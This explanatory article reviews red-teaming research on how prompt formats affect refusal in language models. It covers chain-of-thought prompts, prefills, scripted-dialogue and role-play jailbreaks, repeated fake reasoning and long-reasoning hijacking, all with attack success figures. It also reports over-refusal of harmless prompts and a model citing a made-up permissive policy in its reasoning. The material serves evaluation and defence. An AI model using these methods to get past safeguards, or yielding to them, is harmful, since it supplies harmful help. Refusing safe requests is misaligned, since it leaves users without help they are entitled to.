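# Prompt formats in red-teaming and the structural features that weaken refusal

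## What a red-teaming evaluation measures and what a prompt is made of

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI model by trying to make it behave unsafely, so that its developers can measure and fix its weaknesses. For large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, the usual test is a harmful request. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, and researchers call an input that gets a model to help anyway a jailbreak. An evaluator can present the same request in several arrangements, called prompt formats. The evaluator can ask it outright, ask for step-by-step reasoning, add text after the request, write the first words of the model's answer, or spread the request over a conversation. A model that refuses a request in one format may answer it in another.

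### A conversation as one sequence

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and continues it one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, stresses that chat models work this way too. The user sees separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens in which special markers show where each message starts and ends and whose it is. The chat template determines where those markers go.

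Every message has a role, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the traditional three. System text comes first and holds the operator's instructions, such as the date or a tone to adopt. User text comes from the person asking, and assistant text comes from the model. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model receives a system turn with the operator's instructions, then a user turn with the question. Markers open and close both turns. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without that final marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. When the user asks a second question, the software resends the whole sequence with the first reply included, so the model's earlier words become part of its input.

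Markers differ between models, even between two built from the same base, and sometimes the roles differ too. The template of Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used a safety-minded system prompt for Llama and Qwen models but not for Gemma. Harmony, the template for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, has five roles in a fixed order of authority (system, developer, user, assistant, tool) and puts the model's written reasoning in a separate channel from its final answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tells developers not to show users the reasoning channel, because it did not train that text to the same safety standards as the final answer.

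A role marker's effect on a model comes from training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) isolates this effect with a harmless task. The experimenters put a false sum, 5 × 16 = 96, into a maths problem under five conditions, changing only the role tag around the sum. The tag affected whether models flagged the error. A clean test of prompt formats likewise keeps the content the same while changing its position.

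### How training teaches refusal

Refusal is a late addition to a model. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) recount in *XSTest*, and had to train later versions to decline. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model prompts paired with replies to imitate. Ordinary prompts come with useful replies and harmful prompts come with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the training objective as a loss to minimise:

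loss = − average over examples of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target reply, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the reply so far. Minimising the loss makes the target replies more probable. The same paper cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the mixture was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers commonly add further training on human preferences between replies.

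The prompt appears in the formula only as a condition. Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce replies rather than to predict what users write. For a harmful request, the model therefore learns how to reply starting from the first token after the assistant marker, which is why text already in that position can change the outcome.

Training examples also have a format. For *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), researchers built a safety set with two benign queries for every harmful one and drew each refusal from a fixed list of 20 sentences. The set in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that can call tools, is narrower, with 80 harmful requests, each answered by one of eight short refusals, and 80 benign instructions. None of its records contains a tool call, although the study goes on to test tool use. Both are small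 research sets. Lambert puts a good instruction-tuning set at around a million prompts, and commercial developers presumably cover many more arrangements, but they still have to choose which ones. With multi-turn conversations, for instance, they can train on every assistant reply or only on the last one. Evaluators have to measure whether a refusal learned in one arrangement carries over to another.

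Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues describe a 2023 Llama 2 model that mistook a question about buying a can of coke for a request for drugs. The model fully refused 38% of their safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. The form of the training replies seems to contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a safety reply into a refusal statement and a rationale, and identifies the statement as a significant cause of false refusals. OpenAI has moved away from training for refusal alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, whose safety training focuses on whether the output is safe. A model trained the second way may give a partial, harmless answer where an older one would have declined,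 so an evaluator who only counts refusals will misjudge it.

### From a request to a score

An evaluation starts with a request set, a list of things the model should not help with. The evaluator puts each request into a format and sends it to the model. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat what is being tested as a system, meaning the model and its settings, such as the system prompt and the temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses each token). The settings matter because the same model can have a different refusal rate under a different system prompt, as the Llama 2 figures show. To learn what a format does, an evaluator has to change only the format and keep the requests, the system and the judge the same.

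The judge needs a definition of success. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the unsafe request, even when it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. A response that opens agreeably but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, the evaluation must also specify which text the judge reads. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) calls a response safe only when the reasoning and the final answer are both free of harmful content, so a model that refuses in its answer still fails if its reasoning contains harmful content. Judges also disagree, sometimes widely.

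The result is an attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (harmful requests that the judge counts as answered harmfully ÷ harmful requests asked) × 100%

If an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests and the judge finds 18 harmful answers, the rate is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. With so few successes, this estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from the statistical literature that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable.

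The formula is simple as long as each request gets one response. Many evaluations allow more, and the attempt budget is the number of turns, retries and samples they permit per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" then misleads, because most studies report the share of goals achieved and not the share of attacks that worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this version out. For n requests with up to K responses each:

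ASR = (1/n) × (number of requests with at least one response that the judge counts as harmful)

Suppose the evaluator in the example sends each of the 200 requests five times, and 18 of the requests draw one harmful answer each. The rate is still 9% when counted by request, but it is 1.8% (18 in 1,000) when counted by response. More attempts per request also raise the per-request rate, even if the model stays the same. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

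A difference in rates between two formats can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change. If a second format raises the rate from 9% to 27%, the rise is 18 percentage points, but the rate has also tripled, a relative increase of 200%. A move from 1% to 3% is also a tripling, but it adds only two points. Published papers mix up the two measures. Nguyen and colleagues, comparing two judges on the same attack, give the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% as "93.3%". It is 93.3 points, and the relative fall is about 97%. Li and colleagues describe the effect of one format both as a factor of 3.4 and as a gain of 34.6% to 41.4%, with the gain measured in points. A reader who takes those percentages for relative increases will think the effect far smaller than it was.

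### The request sets

Five request sets recur in this literature. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions written by a language model, with many near-duplicates. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* with 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 400 are text-only, including 200 plain, self-contained requests labelled "standard". SORRY-Bench spreads 440 requests evenly over 44 topics and adds 20 rewordings of each. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 requests in six categories and a judge that grades how specific and convincing an answer is. XSTest measures excessive refusal, using 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, and so can identify a model that gets a low attack success rate by refusing everything.

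Two evaluations that name the same prompt set may use different requests. Nguyen and colleagues took 50 requests from AdvBench, while Li and colleagues took all 520. For StrongREJECT, Li and colleagues used 11,573 prompts made by applying 36 jailbreak methods to the requests, and their version of SORRY-Bench also includes altered prompts. Their baseline on those two sets is therefore not a direct question, although the charts show it as the condition with no added reasoning text.

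### One request in five formats

To illustrate what changes from one format to the next, the examples use the harmless instruction "Explain how to remove limescale from a kettle". For the two formats that need added text, they also use the sentence "Limescale is mostly calcium carbonate."

| Format | What the user sends | What the model's answer already contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The request alone | Nothing |
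| Chain-of-thought | The request, with an instruction to reason step by step | Nothing |
| Suffix | The request, followed by the added sentence | Nothing |
| Response prefix | The request alone | The added sentence |
| Multi-turn | A question about the white crust in kettles and, once the model has replied, the request | Nothing |

Evaluators use the standard format as the baseline for the others. The suffix and response-prefix rows contain the same words, but in the flat sequence the suffix puts the added sentence before the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, while the response prefix puts it after them. Li and colleagues' main comparison places the same text in each of these positions, and they describe it as a study of what those few markers do.

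A response prefix, also called a prefill, needs an interface that lets the user write into the assistant's turn. Prefills have ordinary uses. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a data format, and supplies the opening characters so that the model continues in the right syntax.

In the multi-turn format, the request follows earlier turns of conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the response at turn t as the model's output given the current prompt and all earlier prompts and replies. The kettle request in the last row has the same words as in the first, but the model reads it after an exchange about limescale in which it has already replied.

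### Format, wording and topic

A request's format is its parts, their order, the number of turns and whose turn each part is in. Its topic is what it asks for, and its wording is how it asks. SORRY-Bench varies topic and wording separately. Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 base requests as commands, ten per topic, then rephrased each one in several ways, including as a question, in slang, with misspellings and in other languages. Differences between topics in the base set therefore cannot come from some requests being commands and others questions, and differences between a request and its slang version cannot come from the topic. AdvBench does not allow this check on wording because all its requests are commands.

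These categories overlap in practice. An instruction to reason step by step is often added after the request, which makes a chain-of-thought prompt a suffix as well. The text that Li and colleagues inserted imitates the opening of a model's reasoning, so it is chain-of-thought by content and either a suffix or a response prefix by position. Reports of such tests are clearest when they give both the content and the position. Translation and ciphers change a prompt's wording but not its arrangement, while role-play usually changes both by rewriting the request and surrounding it with a scene.

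Multi-turn attacks are the hardest to classify. The kettle example contains the whole request in its second message, but Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that spread the objective across the conversation, so that each message may look benign by itself and none has to contain the original request. When such an attack succeeds where the direct question failed, the cause could be either the accumulated history or the absence of the wording the model had learned to refuse.

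## The standard format, and what a direct question fails to show

The standard format is the harmful request alone in a single message, and evaluators use it as the baseline for every other format. Without that baseline, they couldn't tell whether an attack with a 20% success rate had weakened refusal or whether the model would have answered a fifth of the requests anyway.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, build this comparison into their score. They send each request to a model plainly, send it again after transforming it with a known jailbreak method, and judge both responses by the same standard. They call the difference the resilience gap:

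resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate on transformed requests

A model that responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 80% of transformed ones has a gap of 15 points. A model with rates of 70% and 55% has the same gap but is much less safe on both kinds of request. Maple and colleagues therefore treat baseline safety and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

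### The Red-Eval study

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) gives an early and stark example of the difference between formats. Its evaluation, Red-Eval, put the same 200 harmful questions to ten systems in three formats.

The standard format was the question alone. The chain-of-thought format added an instruction to reason step by step, which earlier researchers had found could draw out harmful answers. Bhardwaj and Poria's own format, "chain of utterances", is a scripted dialogue between two invented characters, one asking questions and the other answering. The script includes a sample exchange, in which the answering character thinks privately before replying, and instructions to continue in the same way. The harmful question is the asking character's next line, and the model has to write the reply. In a harmless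 version, two characters might discuss housework before one asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Although the script looks like a conversation, the format is single-turn because the whole script sits inside one user message.

The ten systems were GPT-4, ChatGPT and eight open models. Five of the open models are versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, so the eight are less varied than the number suggests. Bhardwaj and Poria trained three of those five themselves. Vicuna-FT had extra training on ordinary conversations, and the two Starling models had extra safety training. GPT-4 labeled each answer as harmful or not, and on a sample of 400 its labels matched those of three human experts more than 98% of the time.

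| System | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Scripted dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 65.1% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0.5% | 72.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5% | 53.2% | 87.5% |
| StableBeluga-13B | 2.6% | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| StableBeluga-7B | 10.2% | 75.5% | 91.5% |
| Vicuna-FT-7B | 9.5% | 46.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama2-FT-7B | 72.2% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Starling (blue) | 1.5% | 48.5% | 76.5% |
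| Starling (blue-red) | 5.0% | 57.0% | 85.5% |

Seven of the eight open models answered no more than about 10% of the direct questions. The eighth, Llama2-FT-7B, answered 72% without a jailbreak. The eight open models averaged about 60% in the chain-of-thought format and 86% in the scripted dialogue. The paper's text gives the chain-of-thought figure as around 47%, but that is close to the average for all ten systems, including the two closed ones that refused almost everything.

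The figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT leave out queries that the provider's content filter blocked. Counting those queries as failed attacks lowers the scripted-dialogue rates to 54% for GPT-4 and 61.5% for ChatGPT, which implies that the filter stopped roughly 34 of the 200 questions for GPT-4 and 31 for ChatGPT. The lower rates include the filter's effect, so they reflect what a user could get from the service rather than how the model alone responds.

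Bhardwaj and Poria also tested the two closed systems on another 1,960 questions, which ChatGPT had generated across ten broad topics, from literature to medicine. GPT-4 answered 0.1% of them when asked directly, 0.4% in the chain-of-thought format and 61.2% in the scripted dialogue. ChatGPT answered 1.8%, 2.7% and 72.8% in the same three formats. The pattern therefore did not depend on the original 200 questions.

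### What the comparison supports

A low score in one format does not guarantee a low score in another. An evaluator who tested GPT-4 in only the first two formats would have recorded no failures in 400 attempts. Direct questions also did not show how much the open models differed. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableBeluga-13B each answered between 2.5% and 2.7% of them, but their chain-of-thought rates ranged from 49% to 63%. The ranking of the models sometimes changed between formats too. Vicuna-FT-7B did worse than Vicuna-7B on direct questions (9.5% against 2.5%) but slightly better in both other formats.

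The effect of safety training is also hard to measure when the baseline rate is already close to zero. Starling (blue) is Vicuna-7B trained further on data that included several thousand safe conversations on harmful topics. Its rate was one percentage point lower than Vicuna-7B's on direct questions (two questions in 200) and 11 points lower in the scripted dialogue (22 questions).

The effect of a format also depends on the model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added about 50 points for Vicuna-7B and nothing for GPT-4. No model in the table did worse on the standard format than on the scripted dialogue, but the ranking changed between two versions of the script. When Bhardwaj and Poria gave the sample exchange a longer answer and asked for a longer reply, GPT-4's rate fell from 65.1% to 36.7%, while ChatGPT's barely changed (72.8% to 73.6%). Vicuna-7B rose by 4 points and StableBeluga-13B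 fell by 10, though the average for the open models stayed at about 86%. A model that resists one version of a format may not resist another, and an average over several models can hide large changes in individual models.

### Which part of the script did the work

The scripted dialogue worked far better than a direct question in 2023, but the results do not show why. Compared with the standard format, the script gave the model a role, showed it an example of compliance, supplied the character's thoughts, added instructions and made the prompt much longer. Any of these changes could have mattered, alone or together.

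Bhardwaj and Poria tested one of them by removing only the thoughts from the script. GPT-4's rate fell from 65.1% to 38.6%, and ChatGPT's from 72.8% to 65.9%. The thoughts therefore contributed much more on GPT-4 than on ChatGPT, but most of the effect remained on both. The paper did not test removing the role or the example, or using the thoughts alone.

A test of the thoughts alone might have given a very different number. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran the kind of experiment that can separate such parts. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing task instructions, and tested all eight combinations on three open models. The request and the wording of each part stayed the same throughout. Averaged over the models, two request sets and four sets of wording, the rates of harmful compliance were:

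| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

The three parts together raised compliance to more than twice the level of about 36% that would be expected if their effects added up. Adding the scenario raised compliance by 5.4 points for a plain request but by 39.4 points for a request that already had the suffix. The scenario's effect can't be given as a single number because it depends on what else is in the prompt.

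The same may be true of the Red-Eval script. The 26.5-point drop on GPT-4 measures how much the thoughts add when the role, example and instructions are already present. Chowdhury and colleagues tested different parts on different models, and their prompts contained no scripted example of compliance, so their percentages don't carry over to the 2023 study. Their results are still a good reason not to attribute that study's result to the dialogue form or any other single feature.

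### Later models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the three Red-Eval formats on current models, but related tests compare plain requests with other altered prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, refused 99.4% of AdvBench requests when they were asked plainly and none when they were placed inside any of four role-play prompts. Part of that change may come from the system message, which accompanied only the plain requests. But Gemma 2 had no system message in either condition, and its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to an average of 4.2%. A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker, so these figures overstate how much harmful help the models gave.

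Maple and colleagues tested eight more recent open-weight models with 264 requests and eleven single-message attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave unsafe responses more often to plain requests, the standard format, than under attack. This reversal does not appear anywhere in the 2023 table.

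Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the reversal but cannot yet choose between them. The models may have recognised the attacks by their form and refused, or failed to understand the transformed requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some of the responses. It flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe on a human-labelled set. Its error rate must be lower across the whole benchmark, since otherwise every measured rate would be above 37.9%, but these errors still mean that small gaps deserve little weight.

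Closed models have improved against published attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests in which the company inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output in at least 99.5% of cases in each of four categories, compared with 93.7% to 98.1% for the older GPT-4o. An unchanged 2023 script would therefore probably be a weak test of a current closed model. Fixed attack sets can also exaggerate how much new models have improved over old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company expected its earlier models to score lower on such a set because attacker models had written the prompts to get past those earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not helped generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's high score more informative.

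### The case against direct requests

The strongest objection to direct-request tests is that good models already score near the maximum. By August 2025, OpenAI considered its standard set of disallowed requests too saturated to show incremental changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing the results. It had already built a harder set from conversations resembling real use, many of them with several turns. The Astra card reports results on that set and on separate tests for over-refusal, fixed jailbreaks and attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI chose the cases in the harder set because existing models handled them badly, so error rates on that set do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

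Direct requests can also mislead about which topics are safe. In Maple and colleagues' results, violent crime had the lowest unsafe rate on plain requests, at 1.56%, and the largest increase under attack, to 16.67%. Requests about indiscriminate weapons went from 3.65% to 17.85%, while privacy requests started at 17.71% and rose only to 20.60%. Privacy looked about eleven times as risky as violent crime on plain requests, but the two were only about four points apart under attack. The violent-crime baseline is imprecise because it rests on three unsafe responses out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models), but the increase is far too large to come from that imprecision alone.

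A single attempt can also understate the risk of a direct request. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request and measured a 50% success rate using a model judge. They conclude that training had made unsafe answers less likely but had not reliably removed them. A report of a direct-request score should therefore also state the number of attempts per request.

### The case for keeping them

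These objections apply mainly to using direct requests as the only test. Direct requests are still necessary as a baseline. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, sexual content had an unsafe rate of 17.67% under attack and 20.31% on plain requests. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence that the attacks worked. The baseline rate also depends on which requests are chosen. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve screening models had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. Their 11% baseline is useful for measuring change, but it does not estimate how often models answer harmful requests in general.

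Direct requests still separate weaker models from stronger ones, and even settings of the same model. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports safe rates on AdvBench from 54.8% to 100% across small open models, with one model falling from 99.8% to 75.0% in its thinking mode. A model with a rate that low needs repair before anyone tries elaborate attacks on it. Direct requests also take no skill, so any user can trigger these failures.

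Developers can use the same test to find regressions between versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 handled single-message harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Its multi-turn results were about the same as those of its predecessor, Mythos 5, so multi-turn tests alone could have missed the decline.

A good score on direct requests is incomplete without an over-refusal score. Anthropic reports both for Claude Opus 5, which kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

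## Chain-of-thought formats

In red-teaming, "chain of thought" can refer to three techniques, which affect refusal differently. An evaluator can ask a model to reason before it answers, which for the kettle request means adding an instruction to work through the problem step by step. An evaluator can also supply text that reads like reasoning, such as a few lines that discuss limescale and decide to explain how to remove it, and the model may adopt that conclusion. With a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought anyway, the evaluator can make the reasoning longer or shorter. This can leave the request unchanged, for example by letting the model reason for 10,000 tokens instead of 500. But researchers sometimes lengthen reasoning by changing the prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the new prompt or the longer reasoning had the effect.

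### Asking for steps

People first asked models for step-by-step reasoning to get better answers to maths and logic problems. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how this affected answers on sensitive subjects in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* They had a language model write 200 explicitly harmful questions and removed the repetitive ones by hand. They then put the questions to three versions of GPT-3, with and without a phrase inviting step-by-step reasoning, and sampled five answers per question in each condition. They labelled each answer as encouraging or discouraging the harmful behaviour.

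| Model | Discouraging answers, asked directly | Discouraging answers, asked for steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% | −1.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% | −3.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% | −53.1 |

The average fall is 19.4 points, but nearly all of it comes from text-davinci-003. The two older models already gave harmful answers to about four-fifths of the direct questions, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. According to Shaikh and colleagues, text-davinci-003 differs from text-davinci-002 only in its reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on human preferences. That training raised refusal by 59 points on direct questions but by only 10 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

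The paper also concludes that better instruction-following reduces the harm from step-by-step prompts. That conclusion comes from its tests of social stereotypes, where text-davinci-003 did slightly better with reasoning than without, but its tests on harmful questions show the opposite.

Shaikh and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, but they suggest that a prompt to "think" lets a model get around its alignment training. Their analysis of the failures suggests, more specifically, that the models reasoned about how to carry out the task and seldom considered whether to do it. About 13% of the faulty chains of thought on harmful questions mentioned that the behaviour was harmful, but most of those went on to help anyway. When a model gave harmful answers both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the step-by-step answer was more detailed, a difference that a yes-or-no label does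 not record.

The phrase's position may also have mattered. In the paper's printed examples, it comes at the start of the answer, and these GPT-3 models continued plain text without a chat template. Its position was therefore closer to that of a response prefix than an instruction in a user's message. The experiment cannot separate the effect of inviting the model to reason from the effect of starting its answer.

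A year later, Bhardwaj and Poria found that step-by-step prompts still worked on the open models they tested but hardly at all on ChatGPT or GPT-4. Reasoning models now write out steps without being asked, so more recent work focuses on the content and length of that reasoning.

### Supplying the reasoning

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, of the University of Chicago's XLab AI Security Team, tested supplied reasoning on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They added text to the user's message that imitated the model's own reasoning and favoured compliance, and they varied how many times it appeared, up to 1,500. The model still wrote its own chain of thought afterwards. (If the same text sits in the model's answer, it replaces that reasoning, which makes it a response prefix.)

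Earlier research had found that prompts with more examples of compliance work better, so the team expected success to rise smoothly with repetition. Instead, the success rate dipped, climbed to a peak at around 1,000 repetitions and then fell. The team reports that the best result was a 13% increase over a single copy.

Roe and colleagues infer that one region of the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, is especially vulnerable. Their data are consistent with this but do not establish it, because each extra copy changes the prompt's length and the position of its parts as well as the number of copies. A test of position alone would move one fixed passage around a prompt of constant length. Alternatively, they suggest that a little imitation can pass for the model's own reasoning, but a thousand copies do not resemble anything the model would write. At 1,024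 repetitions, the model remarked on the repetition in about 31% of its chains of thought.

At 1,024 repetitions, the model mentioned its policy in its reasoning in about 75% of refusals and about 30% of compliant responses. In some compliant responses, it cited a policy that it had made up and that permitted the request. These figures cannot show that citing the policy causes refusal, since a model that is about to refuse has a reason to cite it.

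The attack's success rate of about 85% allows for several retries with different wordings of each request and counts any non-trivial harmful information as a success. Roe and colleagues say a stricter rule would give a much lower figure. They describe the model as exceptionally robust overall and expect that filters for extreme repetition, along with other input cleaning, would stop most uses of this attack.

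### Longer reasoning and its confounds

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot experiment that seems to show directly that longer reasoning weakens refusal. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% of them when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

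The rise from 51% to 80% came with a change of prompt, so longer reasoning may not be the cause. Instructions to work step by step at length could raise compliance by themselves, as a much shorter phrase did for text-davinci-003. The rise from 27% to 51% does not have this problem, but it is the difference between almost no reasoning and ordinary reasoning, so it provides little evidence about what happens as reasoning gets longer.

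The paper's measurements of activity inside the model come closer to isolating the effect of length. Zhao and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in Qwen3-14B that accompanies refusal and changes the model's behaviour when added or removed. They then kept the prompt the same and cut the chain of thought off at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, the pattern weakened on harmful requests but stayed fairly stable on harmless ones. In a separate measurement, the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt was relatively lower. All of these tests used reasoning about an unrelated task, and they measured activity inside one model without counting harmful answers.

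Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort produced no clear trend in compliance. Under the paper's full attack, the model complied with 72% of 50 requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These rates differ by only two to four requests, which is too few to rank the settings.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the length of the reasoning while keeping the request the same. They stopped the reasoning when it reached a set budget, and if the model finished early, they added a word that prompted it to continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models on SORRY-Bench with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Refusal rates in the final answers hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every budget.

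When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead of the answer, however, the proportion free of harmful content fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. Part of the explanation is that each extra token is another chance for harmful text to appear, even if the model is no more willing to help, just as each retry is another chance for an attack to succeed. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test and disagree about whether length weakens safety because one judged the reasoning and the other the answer.

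Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that the length of a model's reasoning affected how often attacks succeeded. They tested three smaller models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell fairly steadily as they reduced the reasoning allowance from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and it was lowest with reasoning switched off. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, attack success stayed high until the allowance fell to about 32 tokens, then dropped sharply.

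Wu and colleagues tested nothing below 100 tokens, so they would have missed a change like the one on WildJailbreak. That doesn't explain the steady decline on StrongREJECT, which began well above 100 tokens. The two teams also used different request sets and judges, and some of Wu and colleagues' models had extra safety training. Any of these differences could account for the disagreement.

### Reasoning about the rules

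OpenAI trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes earlier safety failures partly to models having to respond instantly and partly to their having to infer the rules from labelled examples.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant safety rules into the system prompt and has the model generate chains of thought and answers that refer to the rules. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the resulting examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the training loss given earlier, the target reply y includes reasoning about whether to help, whereas an ordinary refusal example contains only the refusal. In a final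 stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scores the responses.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, identifies the trick, goes through the policy and concludes that it should refuse. OpenAI's o1, trained in this way, resisted StrongREJECT's jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it did not get safer just by refusing more. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its safety training, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from reasoning about rules.

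*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning time within a single model. Forty human red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels.

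| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The three middle levels took about the same number of attempts, and the top three were about equally resistant to prompts found at other levels. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than a comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, because the red-teamers attacked the same model at every level and did not know which level they faced.

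The benefit of more reasoning depended on having a clear rule to apply. For tasks with unambiguous rules, such as ignoring a marked passage while doing a sum, attack success usually approached zero as reasoning increased. But when an automated attacker could rephrase StrongREJECT requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often did so by removing the signs of harmful intent, so an informative answer might no longer break OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the judge and the rules the model had learned.

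They also found that allowing a model more reasoning did not have the same effect as the model using more. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of reasoning runs than on runs of median length. The longest runs seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult attacks might cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so this does not prove that the loops caused the failures. Still, an average improvement can hide individual responses in which long reasoning went with failure.

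*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which also studies using more computing time to gain robustness, reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. The paper attributes this to how closely the parts of an attack resemble what the model saw in training. On this explanation, a model with weak safety training has little for its reasoning to draw on.

### What the reasoning is about

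Most of these results are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on what the model reasons about. A model that examines the request has more chances to notice harm and recall a rule. If an unrelated task occupies its reasoning, or supplied text steers it towards compliance, the model loses those chances however long it reasons. Longer reasoning would then help o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to consider its rules, and hurt a model that uses the extra tokens to work out how to fulfil the request.

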